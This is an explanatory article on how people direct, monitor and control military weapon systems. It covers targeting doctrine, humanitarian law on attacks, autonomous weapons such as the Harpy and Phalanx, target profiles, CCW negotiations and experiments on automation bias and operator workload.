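# Human direction, monitoring and control of military weapon systems

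## Weapons, autonomy and the law of attack

People govern what a military weapon system does through direction, monitoring and control. Direction means deciding the purpose, targets, place, time and limits of a use of force. Monitoring means keeping track of the weapon, the target and the surroundings well enough to notice when those decisions no longer fit. Control means having both the power and the authority to start, change or stop the weapon's action.

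A soldier with a rifle directs, monitors and controls the weapon within a few seconds and has no reason to separate these tasks. With larger weapons, many people divide the tasks among themselves over long periods. A commander may set the limits of a strike in the morning, an analyst in another country may watch the target at noon, and a missile may steer itself through the last seconds of flight, when nobody can call it back. Software does more and more of this work, and governments have argued for over a decade about how much of it people must still do.

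No treaty divides human involvement in weapon systems into direction, monitoring and control. The division is analytical, and one job can combine several functions, as when a drone pilot both monitors and controls. Armed forces also use these words differently. NATO, for instance, lists "direction" among its principles of targeting, meaning that commanders set priorities for the targeting work, resource it and manage it.

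### The steps of an attack

To carry out an attack, a person or a machine has to find a possible target, identify it, select it for attack and engage it, which means using force against it. Afterwards somebody has to assess the result. Soldiers often call this sequence the "kill chain". Official lists divide it into slightly more steps. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) has seven (find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess). The U.S. Department of Defense's targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), uses the same names for the first five, though the Pentagon has since revised the manual.

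Suppose a drone's camera picks up a covered truck that might be carrying a missile launcher. In the finding stage, analysts, or software working for them, notice the truck and judge whether it deserves more attention. To identify it, specialists turn more sensors on it, work out what it is and exactly where it is, and estimate how long the chance to strike will last. They seek what NATO calls positive identification, a reasonable certainty that the object is a valid military objective. Other sensors then stay on the truck so that analysts don't lose it and can learn how civilians come and go around it.

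A commander, or an officer the commander has authorized, selects the target. This person checks the proposed strike against the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when a force may shoot) and an estimate of civilian harm, matches a weapon to the target and gives final approval. The operator, who may be a pilot, a gunner or a drone crew, carries out the engagement while staff keep watching the scene. Finally, analysts examine what the strike did, including any harm to civilians, and advise whether to strike again.

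Legal advisers assist from the first discovery of a target to the engagement, but the commander remains responsible. The commander's approval does not excuse the operator. Under NATO doctrine, the people who carry out an attack must themselves apply the law to the facts they have and to those they should reasonably have obtained.

The designer of a weapon also influences the attack by deciding what the operator will see on the screen and be able to control. For a weapon that selects its own targets, designers and military programmers also set the target profile, a description (such as a radar signal or the shape of a vehicle) that the weapon compares with what its sensors detect. They may do so years before anyone knows where the weapon will be used.

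The time these steps take varies widely. In what NATO calls deliberate targeting, staff research a target in advance. A board chaired by the commander, with operations, intelligence and legal staff, then validates it, and the commander's approved list serves as a formal order to attack. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours, and fits the same checks into the time available. Some engagements are too immediate for either procedure. The most important human decision in an attack can therefore come long before the launch, which matters when judging whether a person "made the decision".

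### Three rules on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, contains many rules on weapons and on the treatment of people. Whether a particular attack may go ahead depends mainly on three of them.

- *Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the military ones. A crew may fire at a tank but not at the bus behind it.
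- *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A commander may not bring down an inhabited apartment block to kill one sentry on its roof.
- *Precautions* oblige attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and to call the attack off if the facts change. A pilot who sees a family walk on to the bridge waits, or turns away.

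These rules make different demands on a machine. Distinction is partly a problem of recognition, and a good sensor may well be able to tell a tank from a bus. It is harder to recognise a soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, whom the law protects even though he wears the same uniform as before. Proportionality requires judgement rather than recognition. The attacker must weigh civilian lives against military advantage, which have no common unit, and the advantage depends on what the commander is trying to achieve that day. NATO staff use an American method to estimate civilian harm, but the alliance's doctrine treats the estimate as an aid to the commander's judgement, not a replacement for it. Precautions are required for as long as the attack lasts, so a person or machine must be able to notice civilians, such as a family on a bridge, until it ends.

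NATO allies disagree about what an attacker should do when in doubt. Under the NATO text, an attacker who doubts whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action must presume that it is not. The United States entered a reservation to this rule in 2021, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that the presumption might demand more certainty than combat allows. A human pilot's response to doubt is a matter of attitude, but when a weapon scores how well an object fits a target profile, an engineer has to set the score below which it does not fire.

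### Semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous weapons

The most widely used classification of weapons by autonomy is based on who selects the target. It comes from the U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). States discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) use a similar description.

A *semi-autonomous weapon* attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that a person has chosen. With the Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, a gunner locks the missile's heat-sensing seeker on to a particular tank and fires, and the missile then steers itself while the gunner takes cover. A semi-autonomous weapon may also search for possible targets, track them, rank those already chosen and time the shot, so long as an operator decides which targets it attacks. The Pentagon includes missiles whose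 seekers activate only after launch. With these, the human choice depends on tactics, because the crew must time and aim the launch so that the chosen target is probably the only one the seeker will detect.

An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a person intervening in those steps. The Harpy, an Israeli munition from the early 1990s, does this with fairly simple technology. It is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead. Its crew send it to an area, where it circles until it detects the emissions of an enemy radar and then dives on the source. The crew choose the area and the kind of target, but nobody approves the particular radar. A newer version can keep searching for up to nine hours.

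The *supervised autonomous weapon*, which a person watches and can stop, falls between the two, although the Pentagon classes it as a type of autonomous weapon. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, protects warships against incoming missiles. In automatic mode it detects an approaching object, checks its track against preset criteria and opens fire. The crew member who switches it on can also switch it off. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, named Phalanx among the highly automatic systems that had caused little public worry and suggested finding out why. Part of the reason is surely that few civilian objects fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile.

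"Operator" in these definitions means a human being. The Pentagon deleted the word "human" before "operator" when it rewrote its directive in 2023, but as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, the new text defines an operator as a person.

The boundary between the classes is less firm than the definitions suggest. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies as a "specific target group", but all tanks of a given model do not. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a Just Security analysis published in July 2026 while the Pentagon was reviewing the directive, describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one at a time, or how they would identify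 those that belonged to the original group. Because the group the commander chose no longer exists, the drones must search to reconstruct it, and the more they search, the less the commander is choosing the targets.

The same weapon can be autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on how it is used. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as able to fly a whole mission with a person only supervising. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each target, which would make the Altius semi-autonomous in practice. This can make disputes about actual use hard to resolve. A UN report in 2021 described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to its operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer rejects that description and says that a human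 operator performs the drone's strikes. Inspecting a Kargu-2 would not settle the dispute, because the answer depends on how its users had set it during the attack.

### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role rather than the weapon. A person is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot attack without their approval, and *on the loop* if it attacks unless they stop it. People are *out of the loop* if nobody takes part between activation and attack. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with supervised ones, which would put the Harpy out of the loop.

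A semi-autonomous weapon may leave its user with less power to stop an attack than an autonomous one. The gunner of a Javelin, a semi-autonomous weapon, is in the loop when firing but out of it during the missile's flight, because the standard missile cannot receive commands after launch. The operator of a Phalanx, an autonomous weapon, does not choose the gun's targets but can stop it from firing.

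The labels also leave out what the person knows. An officer who approves a strike after watching the house on video for an hour is in the loop, and so is one who approves it after looking at a coloured square on a map for ten seconds. The Phalanx operator is on the loop, but a fast missile may leave too little time to judge whether the gun has made a mistake. A Harpy crew is out of the loop but might have excellent intelligence about every radar in the area. UNIDIR found the loop a "somewhat ambiguous" idea and observed that control in the military sense covers several processes, including collecting intelligence, analysing the context, identifying the target, judging proportionality and deciding to attack. The person who makes that final decision may have had no part in the earlier processes.

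In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that allows for more use of artificial intelligence in designating targets, according to Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026), which relies on internal documents seen by Bloomberg. An official publication, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026), also announces an Air Force targeting manual updated from the joint one. Wondrasek's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on a software company's blog, quotes the doctrine as foreseeing a move from the human in the loop to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Wondrasek takes this to end the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. That may be right, but the quoted words do not establish it, since an "action" could be a shot or a suggestion on a screen.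 American commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026) distinguish software that supports the kill chain from software that controls it, and say that people remain the final decision-makers.

### Two senses of "control"

Much of the debate about these weapons confuses two meanings of "control". In the narrow sense, it means intervening in an attack by starting, changing or stopping it. A gunner who cannot recall a missile has lost control of it in this sense, however carefully he chose his target. The wide sense, called *meaningful human control*, also includes direction and monitoring. Many states and organisations want every weapon to meet this standard, though its exact content is disputed. "Control" on its own is clearest when used only in the narrow sense.

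Even the plainer phrase "human control" is disputed. UNIDIR noted that some people take it to mean that an operator monitors the system and makes every critical decision, including the decision to attack a given target. Others hold that people can exercise enough control through design, by making sure that a weapon works reliably and predictably, without anyone approving each attack. A commander might launch a Harpy, with no link to call it back, over an area where there is good reason to think that every radar is military. The Harpy would plainly be outside human control on the first view, but might be under enough control on the second. Two governments could therefore agree on exactly how the Harpy works and still disagree about whether it is under human control.

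## Direction: deciding what force is for and where it stops

A commander directs a Harpy only by choosing its search area and the kind of target it may strike. If nobody can recall the weapon, those choices may be the only influence a person has over it. A narrow target description, a small area and a short search leave much less uncertainty about what it will strike than a loose description and a nine-hour search over a busy district, even if the same officer approves both on the same form.

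### From political aim to mission settings

Direction starts with governments. In a NATO operation, the member states, meeting as the North Atlantic Council, approve the sets of targets that the force may consider, and they can reserve sensitive ones for higher approval. The commander then issues guidance on what the operation should achieve. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the research, validation and approval that follow as a series of filters. Some objects go on a no-strike list, and others go on a restricted list, which permits attacks only under stated conditions. The commander ranks what remains.

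An invented case shows how the levels fit together. A government orders its forces to protect ships evacuating civilians from a port. The commander's intent is to stop enemy missile launchers from firing on the port for three days. The rules of engagement allow strikes on launchers but forbid them near the town's hospital. The target list names two launchers at known sites. A third launcher moves around, so the crew enter mission settings into a weapon: a target profile, a search area and a time when the search must end.

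The weapon receives only those last settings, not the reasons for them. If the ships leave a day early, the strike no longer has a purpose, but a launcher inside the area still matches the profile. Whoever writes the settings has to express an aim in quantities that a sensor or clock can measure, and these always leave out part of the aim.

### Choosing an object and choosing a description

Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper from a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, separates weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from those that apply it to a "what". An artillery crew choose where and when a shell should land because they believe the target is there. They may be wrong, but they don't need a formal description of the target. With the second kind of weapon, the user supplies a description and some limits, and the weapon strikes whenever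 its sensor data match the description within those limits.

This lets a force attack things it cannot locate in advance and react faster than a person could. But it also weakens direction, because users do not choose, and probably will not know, which object sets off a strike or exactly when and where it happens, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

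A target profile only approximates the intended targets. The landmine is the simplest example. A typical anti-personnel mine is meant for soldiers, but it explodes under any weight of more than about 10 kilograms, so a child, a cow or a car can also set it off. Fewer things can set off an anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kilograms, but a farmer's lorry still can, as well as an army one. A profile built on the sound of one particular warship may match almost nothing else. However, a weapon with a narrower profile may miss real targets whose signals differ slightly from the stored ones. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) suggested that a weapon with a broad profile might need tighter limits on area and time than one with a narrow profile.

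To direct a weapon by profile, a commander must know what else fits that profile. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that detects the heat of vehicle engines. If engineers test it only on armoured vehicles and report that it attacks armoured vehicles, they mislead the commander, since a bus has a hot engine too. Machine learning makes the problem worse because engineers may be unable to work out which features of an object trigger recognition, and the objects the software wrongly accepts may look nothing like the target to a person. A profile that changes after launch is even harder to justify, because the commander approved a different one.

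Some people have proposed giving the weapon a second description, of things it must not attack, such as ambulances. The organisation Article 36 objects that many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances and that their markings are not always visible. The law also presumes that things are civilian unless evidence shows otherwise, whereas a list of protected objects puts the burden on civilians to match it. And commanders who trust such a filter may use the weapon in places they would otherwise have avoided. Article 36 is less worried about a ship's missile-defence gun that stops firing when an aircraft crosses its line of fire, provided the crew supervise the gun as closely as they would without this feature. The ship's surroundings are simpler, and aircraft are easier to recognise.

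Sometimes a single setting determines whether the user is choosing a specific object to attack or any object that fits a description. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael, uses software trained to recognise types of target. Before release, the pilot selects a target type and assigns a particular target to each bomb. Sari reports that in 2019 Rafael's position was that customers must decide, through their own policy and rules of engagement, whether a bomb may attack something else if it cannot find its assigned target. The company described automatic selection of a second target as a possible later upgrade. With that upgrade, a single line in the rules of engagement could allow a bomb assigned to one launcher to attack any launcher its software recognises.

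### Groups that people pick and classes that weapons search

The same distinction came up in Geneva in September 2026 at the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that drafts common text on autonomous weapons by consensus. Under the draft's description, a weapon was not autonomous if the people responsible for the attack determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". Several governments asked what qualified as a group. If "all enemy tanks in this province" did, the text would exclude most autonomous weapons.

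The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to the UN's automatic transcript of the session (UN, 2026). Before the adoption, the chair put on record the understanding that a specific group is one that the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. If people define only a category or class, and the system determines which of its members to identify, select and engage, the system remains an autonomous weapon.

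Writing a target profile is therefore a form of direction, but on this reading it is not the same as choosing the targets. The chair's statement explains the text but is not part of it, so a government could later dispute the statement. None did when the chair invited comments.

### How much one decision can cover

The law of war regulates "attacks", which Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Human judgement has to cover each attack, so the scope of that judgement depends on what counts as one attack. The user of a weapon that can strike ten times in a week may be launching one attack or ten, and the attack may begin when the user activates the weapon or only when the weapon detects something.

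The ICRC counts each engagement of a specific person or object as a separate attack, but holds that all of these attacks begin when the weapon is activated. This is meant to ensure that each strike is lawful on its own and that the judgement is made at the last moment when a person can still make it. On this view, a commander must assess in advance every strike that might occur anywhere in the area while the weapon is active, whatever triggers it, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC finds a precedent in the CCW's protocol on mines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine.

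Article 36 is more concerned with how much can count as a single attack. If a government may call a month of strikes across a province one attack, a single approval covers them all and the duty to judge each attack means very little. The organisation would forbid a weapon to go from one attack to the next unless a person makes a new legal decision, and would forbid planners to merge separate military objectives into one. It also wants a person to make the judgement shortly before the weapon starts searching, because a decision made days earlier may be out of date.

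Sari disputes that the commander can finish the legal work at activation. In Sari's reading, the duty to verify a target concerns the specific object. A commander who knows that rocket launchers are military still does not know whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Verification therefore continues after activation, and the weapon carries out part of it. With the Harpy munition, people decide beforehand that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and set how certain a match must be. The munition then collects signals, compares them with its library and selects one emitter. Proportionality raises the same difficulty, because nobody can estimate the harm to bystanders without knowing which radar the munition will hit and what is next to it.

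Sari is right that something remains to be verified after launch, but the Harpy can verify only some of it. A matching signal is good evidence that the object is an enemy radar, but it gives no evidence about who lives nearby. If nobody is watching, the only judgement about those residents is the one people made before launch. This supports the ICRC's practical demand for strict limits, whichever theory of "attack" is correct.

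There is no agreed figure for how long a weapon may operate or how wide an area it may cover, and Article 36 suspects that any fixed cap on the number of strikes would be arbitrary. Governments have come closer to agreeing on what kinds of limit to set. The draft reproduced in Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) would have had states limit the types of target, the duration, geographical scope and scale of operation, and the number of engagements. It also mentioned ways to ensure that the search ends, such as deactivation by an operator or a self-destruct mechanism.

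These operating limits work by keeping the commander's assumptions true. An officer who knows that a stretch of open sea holds only warships may rely on that for hours, while what the officer knows about a city street can be out of date in minutes. The limits need to apply to the period when the weapon can detect and strike, which may be much shorter than its flight. A drone might cross 200 kilometres of farmland with its attack function switched off and search for targets only in the last five.

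### Counting wrong matches

Some invented numbers show why area matters so much. A weapon is looking for one type of missile launcher mounted on a lorry. It searches 40 square kilometres, in which civilian lorries of similar shape occur at an average of 0.5 per square kilometre. The weapon wrongly accepts 1% of the lookalikes it meets. The expected number of wrong matches is the density multiplied by the area and the error rate:

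0.5 × 40 × 0.01 = 0.2

The area holds about 20 lookalikes, and the weapon will wrongly match a civilian lorry about once in every five such missions. If the lorries are spread evenly, halving the area to 20 square kilometres leaves 10 lookalikes and halves the expected number of wrong matches to 0.1. The reduction will be much larger if the planner removes the half containing the market town, and close to zero if the planner removes the empty half. The length of the search also matters. If another 20 civilian lorries drive into the original area during a long search, the expected number doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

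An average of 0.2 wrong matches across the full area means about an 18% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). For half the area, the chance is about 10%. Both figures assume that errors are independent, meaning that mistaking one lorry makes the weapon no more likely to mistake the next.

It is optimistic to assume that the errors are independent, because the same sensor and software examine every lorry. Whatever causes one error, perhaps a common type of tarpaulin, may cause others. In the extreme case, the weapon accepts all 20 lorries as targets in one mission out of a hundred and none in the other 99. The average is still 0.2 per mission, but a weapon with enough ammunition could destroy 20 civilian lorries in that one mission. A limit on the number of engagements guards against this, while a limit on area only reduces how many lorries there are to hit.

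The share of strikes that would be wrong depends on whether a real target is present, as well as on the 1% error rate. Suppose there is one real launcher in the area and the weapon always recognises it. The weapon will produce an average of 1.2 matches per mission, of which 0.2 are wrong, so one match in six is a civilian lorry even though the error rate is only 1%. If the launcher has already driven away, every match is wrong. A commander therefore needs to know how likely it is that the target is there, which no test of the weapon can establish.

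### The Red Cross proposals on types of target

Limits on area and time reduce the number of mistakes a weapon can make. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants to rule out whole types of target. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), issued in August, the ICRC asked states to add two provisions to their draft. The first would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Earlier drafts, including the one from December 2025, contained the second limit, but it was later removed.

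The argument about people is that their legal status can change quickly and a sensor can detect little of it. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it may briefly produce similar data. There is no agreed gesture of surrender that an engineer could program the weapon to respect. France and Belgium regard the white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to talk. It is also hard to detect whether a civilian is protected, since one who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps the law's protection, while one who steals them for the enemy loses it during the theft. If an army released such weapons in large numbers and they could not recognise the wounded, the result might resemble an order to leave no survivors, which the law forbids.

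One answer is to use anti-personnel weapons only where there are no civilians, such as inside a fenced and guarded zone. That would solve much of the problem of distinguishing civilians from combatants, but it would not protect an enemy soldier lying unconscious inside the fence. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argues for a prohibition on weapons that target people, while warning that this would not be enough by itself. Such a ban would apply only to weapons designed to target people, so a munition that targets tanks would remain legal even though it kills their crews.

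The case for the second limit rests on the different ways an object can become a military objective. A tank is one by nature. A hill may become one by its location, a hotel by its use as a barracks, and a bridge by its purpose if enemy troops are about to cross it. The last three can lose that status within hours. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service before the strike. The bus looks the same throughout, so a profile that matched it while it carried soldiers will still match it once its passengers are civilians.

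Some governments reject the approach behind both proposals. According to the UN transcript, Turkey told the September session that references to control and human judgement in the text set no new legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. Turkey did not discuss limits on target types, but its position is incompatible with the limits the ICRC proposes, which the ICRC describes as additions to existing law. Sari records a related concern among other delegations, which wanted a narrow definition of autonomous weapons so that new rules would not cover systems that armies already use lawfully. Their examples included homing and "fire-and-forget" missiles.

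This objection is partly right. Existing law already forbids an attack on the bus once the soldiers have left, and a rule based on types would also forbid some attacks that could be lawful, such as a strike on army-requisitioned lorries at a desert depot that no civilian can reach. The rule's advantage is that people can check it in advance. Before launch, a commander can find out whether a profile describes tanks or buses, but not who will be riding in a bus that afternoon. The rule would also forbid few lawful attacks at present, since armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature. It will forbid more if, as Sari expects, better sensors and software widen the range of targets. The commander would still have much to judge, because a tank is a military objective by nature even when it is parked beside a clinic.

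### A sea mine, an anti-radar munition and a column of tanks

The crew laying a sea mine choose exactly where it goes, but not which ship it will strike or when. The ICRC regards mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while Sari excludes them because they react to whatever arrives without comparing it to anything. For direction, this classification matters less than what sets the mine off. A mine that responds only to the sound of a certain class of warship would satisfy the ICRC's limit on objects, but one that responds to any large steel hull would not, because it would also sink a ferry. Timing is the more serious weakness, because a warship sounds the same the day after a ceasefire as it did the day before. Unless the mine disarms itself, it can still attack after the war that justified laying it has ended.

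An anti-radar munition can also leave the place of the strike open, depending on how the crew fire it. The American HARM missile homes in on radar emissions, and crews normally launch it at a radar they have already identified, so a person has chosen the target. If they widen the settings so that the missile may accept any radar of a given class within a search area, they are using it much as others use a Harpy. The Harpy poses a comparatively low risk of wrong strikes. The signal it detects also identifies the object as a hostile air-defence radar, whereas the SPICE-250 relies on visual features that its software has learned to associate with a type of target. Each Harpy also carries only one warhead, so it can make only one wrong strike. However, the signal does not show what surrounds the radar. If the crew cannot rule out a radar on the roof of an apartment block, they have to shrink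 the search area or not launch.

A munition assigned to one column of tanks has the least choice of target. Suppose a commander watches twelve tanks moving along a road and sends a munition against them. The munition picks which of the twelve to hit, but on the chair's understanding the column is a specific group because the commander determined it. The column remains a specific group only while the munition can tell these tanks from others. If they scatter among tanks of the same model, like the formation in Just Security's example, the munition is searching for a class of target rather than a specific group.

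Tight limits can prevent this. If the munition may search only that stretch of road, and only during the ten minutes when no other tank could get there, anything that fits the profile almost certainly belongs to the column. A munition allowed to search the whole valley for an hour will attack any tank that fits the profile, even though the order still names the column.

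## Monitoring: knowing what the weapon is doing

A commander who lets a munition search one stretch of road for ten minutes is assuming that no other tank can get there in time. If a friendly platoon takes a short cut onto that road, the attack becomes a mistake, even though the order is still clear and the munition works as designed. The mistake will go unnoticed unless someone is monitoring the situation.

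Monitoring a weapon means tracking the weapon itself, its target and the surroundings. The operator needs to know where the weapon is, whether its sensors and data link work, what mode it is in and what it currently treats as a target. The target may move, turn out to be something else or stop being a lawful target, for instance because its crew surrender. There may be civilians, friendly troops or a clinic nearby, and who and what is there changes over time. A weapon's instruments usually produce plenty of data about the weapon but much less about the people nearby, so an operator may know a drone's exact battery level without knowing who is in the house below it.

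### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

Researchers call a person's grasp of a changing scene *situation awareness*. The American engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the elements of the surroundings, comprehending the current situation and projecting what will happen next (summarised in Cummings and Mitchell, 2008, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*).

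Suppose a missile is four minutes away from a launcher parked in a village. On a thermal camera, the operator sees several small warm shapes leaving a building 300 metres from the launcher. To recognise them as children, the operator has to know that the building is a school and that lessons have just ended. If the children walk home past the launcher at 75 metres a minute, they will reach it at the same time as the missile. An operator who recognises the children but doesn't work out where they will be could think they are far enough away and let the strike go ahead.

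Better cameras mostly help the operator perceive the scene. Projecting what will happen next depends on knowing the place and the weapon, and the longer the weapon takes to arrive, the further ahead the operator has to think. With a weapon that selects its own targets, the operator must also predict what the weapon will do when it encounters something new.

### Why people watch machines badly

A pilot who flies a drone by hand has to watch it, but someone supervising a drone that flies itself may have nothing to do for hours, and attention drifts. Cummings and Mitchell point out that situation awareness falls when the workload is very low, because of boredom and complacency, as well as when it is very high. Skills also decay. A crew that rarely identifies aircraft without help gets worse at it, but will still need the skill when the software cannot handle a situation.

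Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output, for example by approving a strike on a lorry that software has labelled a launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came. Omission is the bigger worry for monitoring, since a person monitoring a weapon spends most of the time looking at a screen with no alerts.

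Improving the software can make people check it less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more errors of this sort with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Checking highly accurate software rarely turns up a mistake. An operator who checks 20 identifications a day from software that errs once in a thousand will encounter a mistake about every 50 days. On the other days, skipping the checks has no visible effect.

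People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct output, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Misplaced trust is not always the operator's fault. If standing procedures require staff to rely on software more than its accuracy warrants, an alert operator who follows them will still repeat the software's mistakes.

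### Experiments on automation bias

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain studied the problem while working on a control screen for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the U.S. Navy wanted operators to be able to redirect in flight. The Navy foresaw strikes of up to 128 missiles, some of which would circle until a new target appeared. An operator would have to pick a missile for that target before time ran out.

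The researchers trained 64 engineering students for about an hour and a half and gave them a paper version of the screen, a grid of missiles and targets. Each student solved one problem with the grid alone and one with added icons that ranked three candidate missiles by how well they suited the new target. The ranking was wrong for half of the students, because they had intelligence that the software's formula could not take into account.

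Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, but it made no significant difference to how often they chose correctly. Those with a wrong ranking made more mistakes than those with a right one (p = 0.024, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in 40 experiments). This suggests automation bias but does not prove it, because the extra intelligence may itself have made the problem harder. As a precaution, Cummings and Guerlain decided that software in their next prototype would work out which missiles could reach the target with enough fuel and the right warhead, and the operator would choose among them without a recommendation.

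*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft from partly hidden pictures.

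After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was right, which made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no recommendation and their first answer was final.

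People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. These percentages measure how far people relied on AI, which is only part of what "automation bias" means, because much of the advice was correct and switching to a correct answer is not a mistake.

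The best military evidence so far comes from the U.S. Military Academy at West Point, where Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

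Cadets followed AI advice to switch to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these rounds, and civilians did so in 9.0%. Those percentages count all these rounds, including those in which the advice was right. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI, the researchers estimated the chance of following wrong advice at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped, but they cannot show that it did, because the cadets volunteered for a little course credit and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was far more familiar. The cadets also responded much more to how the adviser was described, switching nearly twice as often when it was said to have been extensively tested. That is sensible as long as the description is true.

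The study found no difference in algorithm aversion between cadets and civilians. By its count, cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44% of the rounds and civilians in 45%. These figures are hard to interpret. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the correct advice and had nothing to change.

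A more serious limitation for monitoring is that the experiment could detect only errors of commission, because no participant had to notice something the software had missed. The whole survey also took a median of 12 minutes, whereas a military watch lasts hours.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* proposed a formula for the number of robots that one person can operate at once. The formula uses neglect time (NT), which is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time (IT), which is how long a person needs to check the machine and put it right.

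fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1

If a drone can be left alone for 60 seconds and each check takes 15, the operator can check four other drones before returning to the first. The fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can handle, is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5.

Real operators fall short of this. As Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, explain, the formula assumes that machines never have to queue for help, that the operator is never idle while one of them needs attention, and that the operator always turns to the right one. A corrected version adds the waiting time (WT) that builds up when these assumptions fail:

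fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone waits an average of 15 seconds for attention, the fan-out falls to 60 ÷ 30 + 1 = 3.

Cummings and Mitchell measured such delays with 12 people, nine of them serving officers or in officer training. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Including the delays lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software helped. Most of the waiting happened because operators hadn't noticed that a drone needed them (63% of it in the easier session and 72% in the harder one). Even in the most automated version, where the drones armed and fired unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, the predicted fan-out fell by 36%. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The finding that unnoticed problems caused more delay than queues is more useful, because an operator can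 see a queue and ask for help.

A swarm of 50 drones would need ten operators at five drones each, or 17 with the waiting time included. One operator checking all 50 in turn would get back to each drone every 12.5 minutes, so each would run acceptably for a minute and then go more than 11 minutes without the attention it needed. For one person to manage the whole swarm, each drone would have to be safe to leave alone for 49 × 15 seconds, or just over 12 minutes, and for twice as long with the waiting time.

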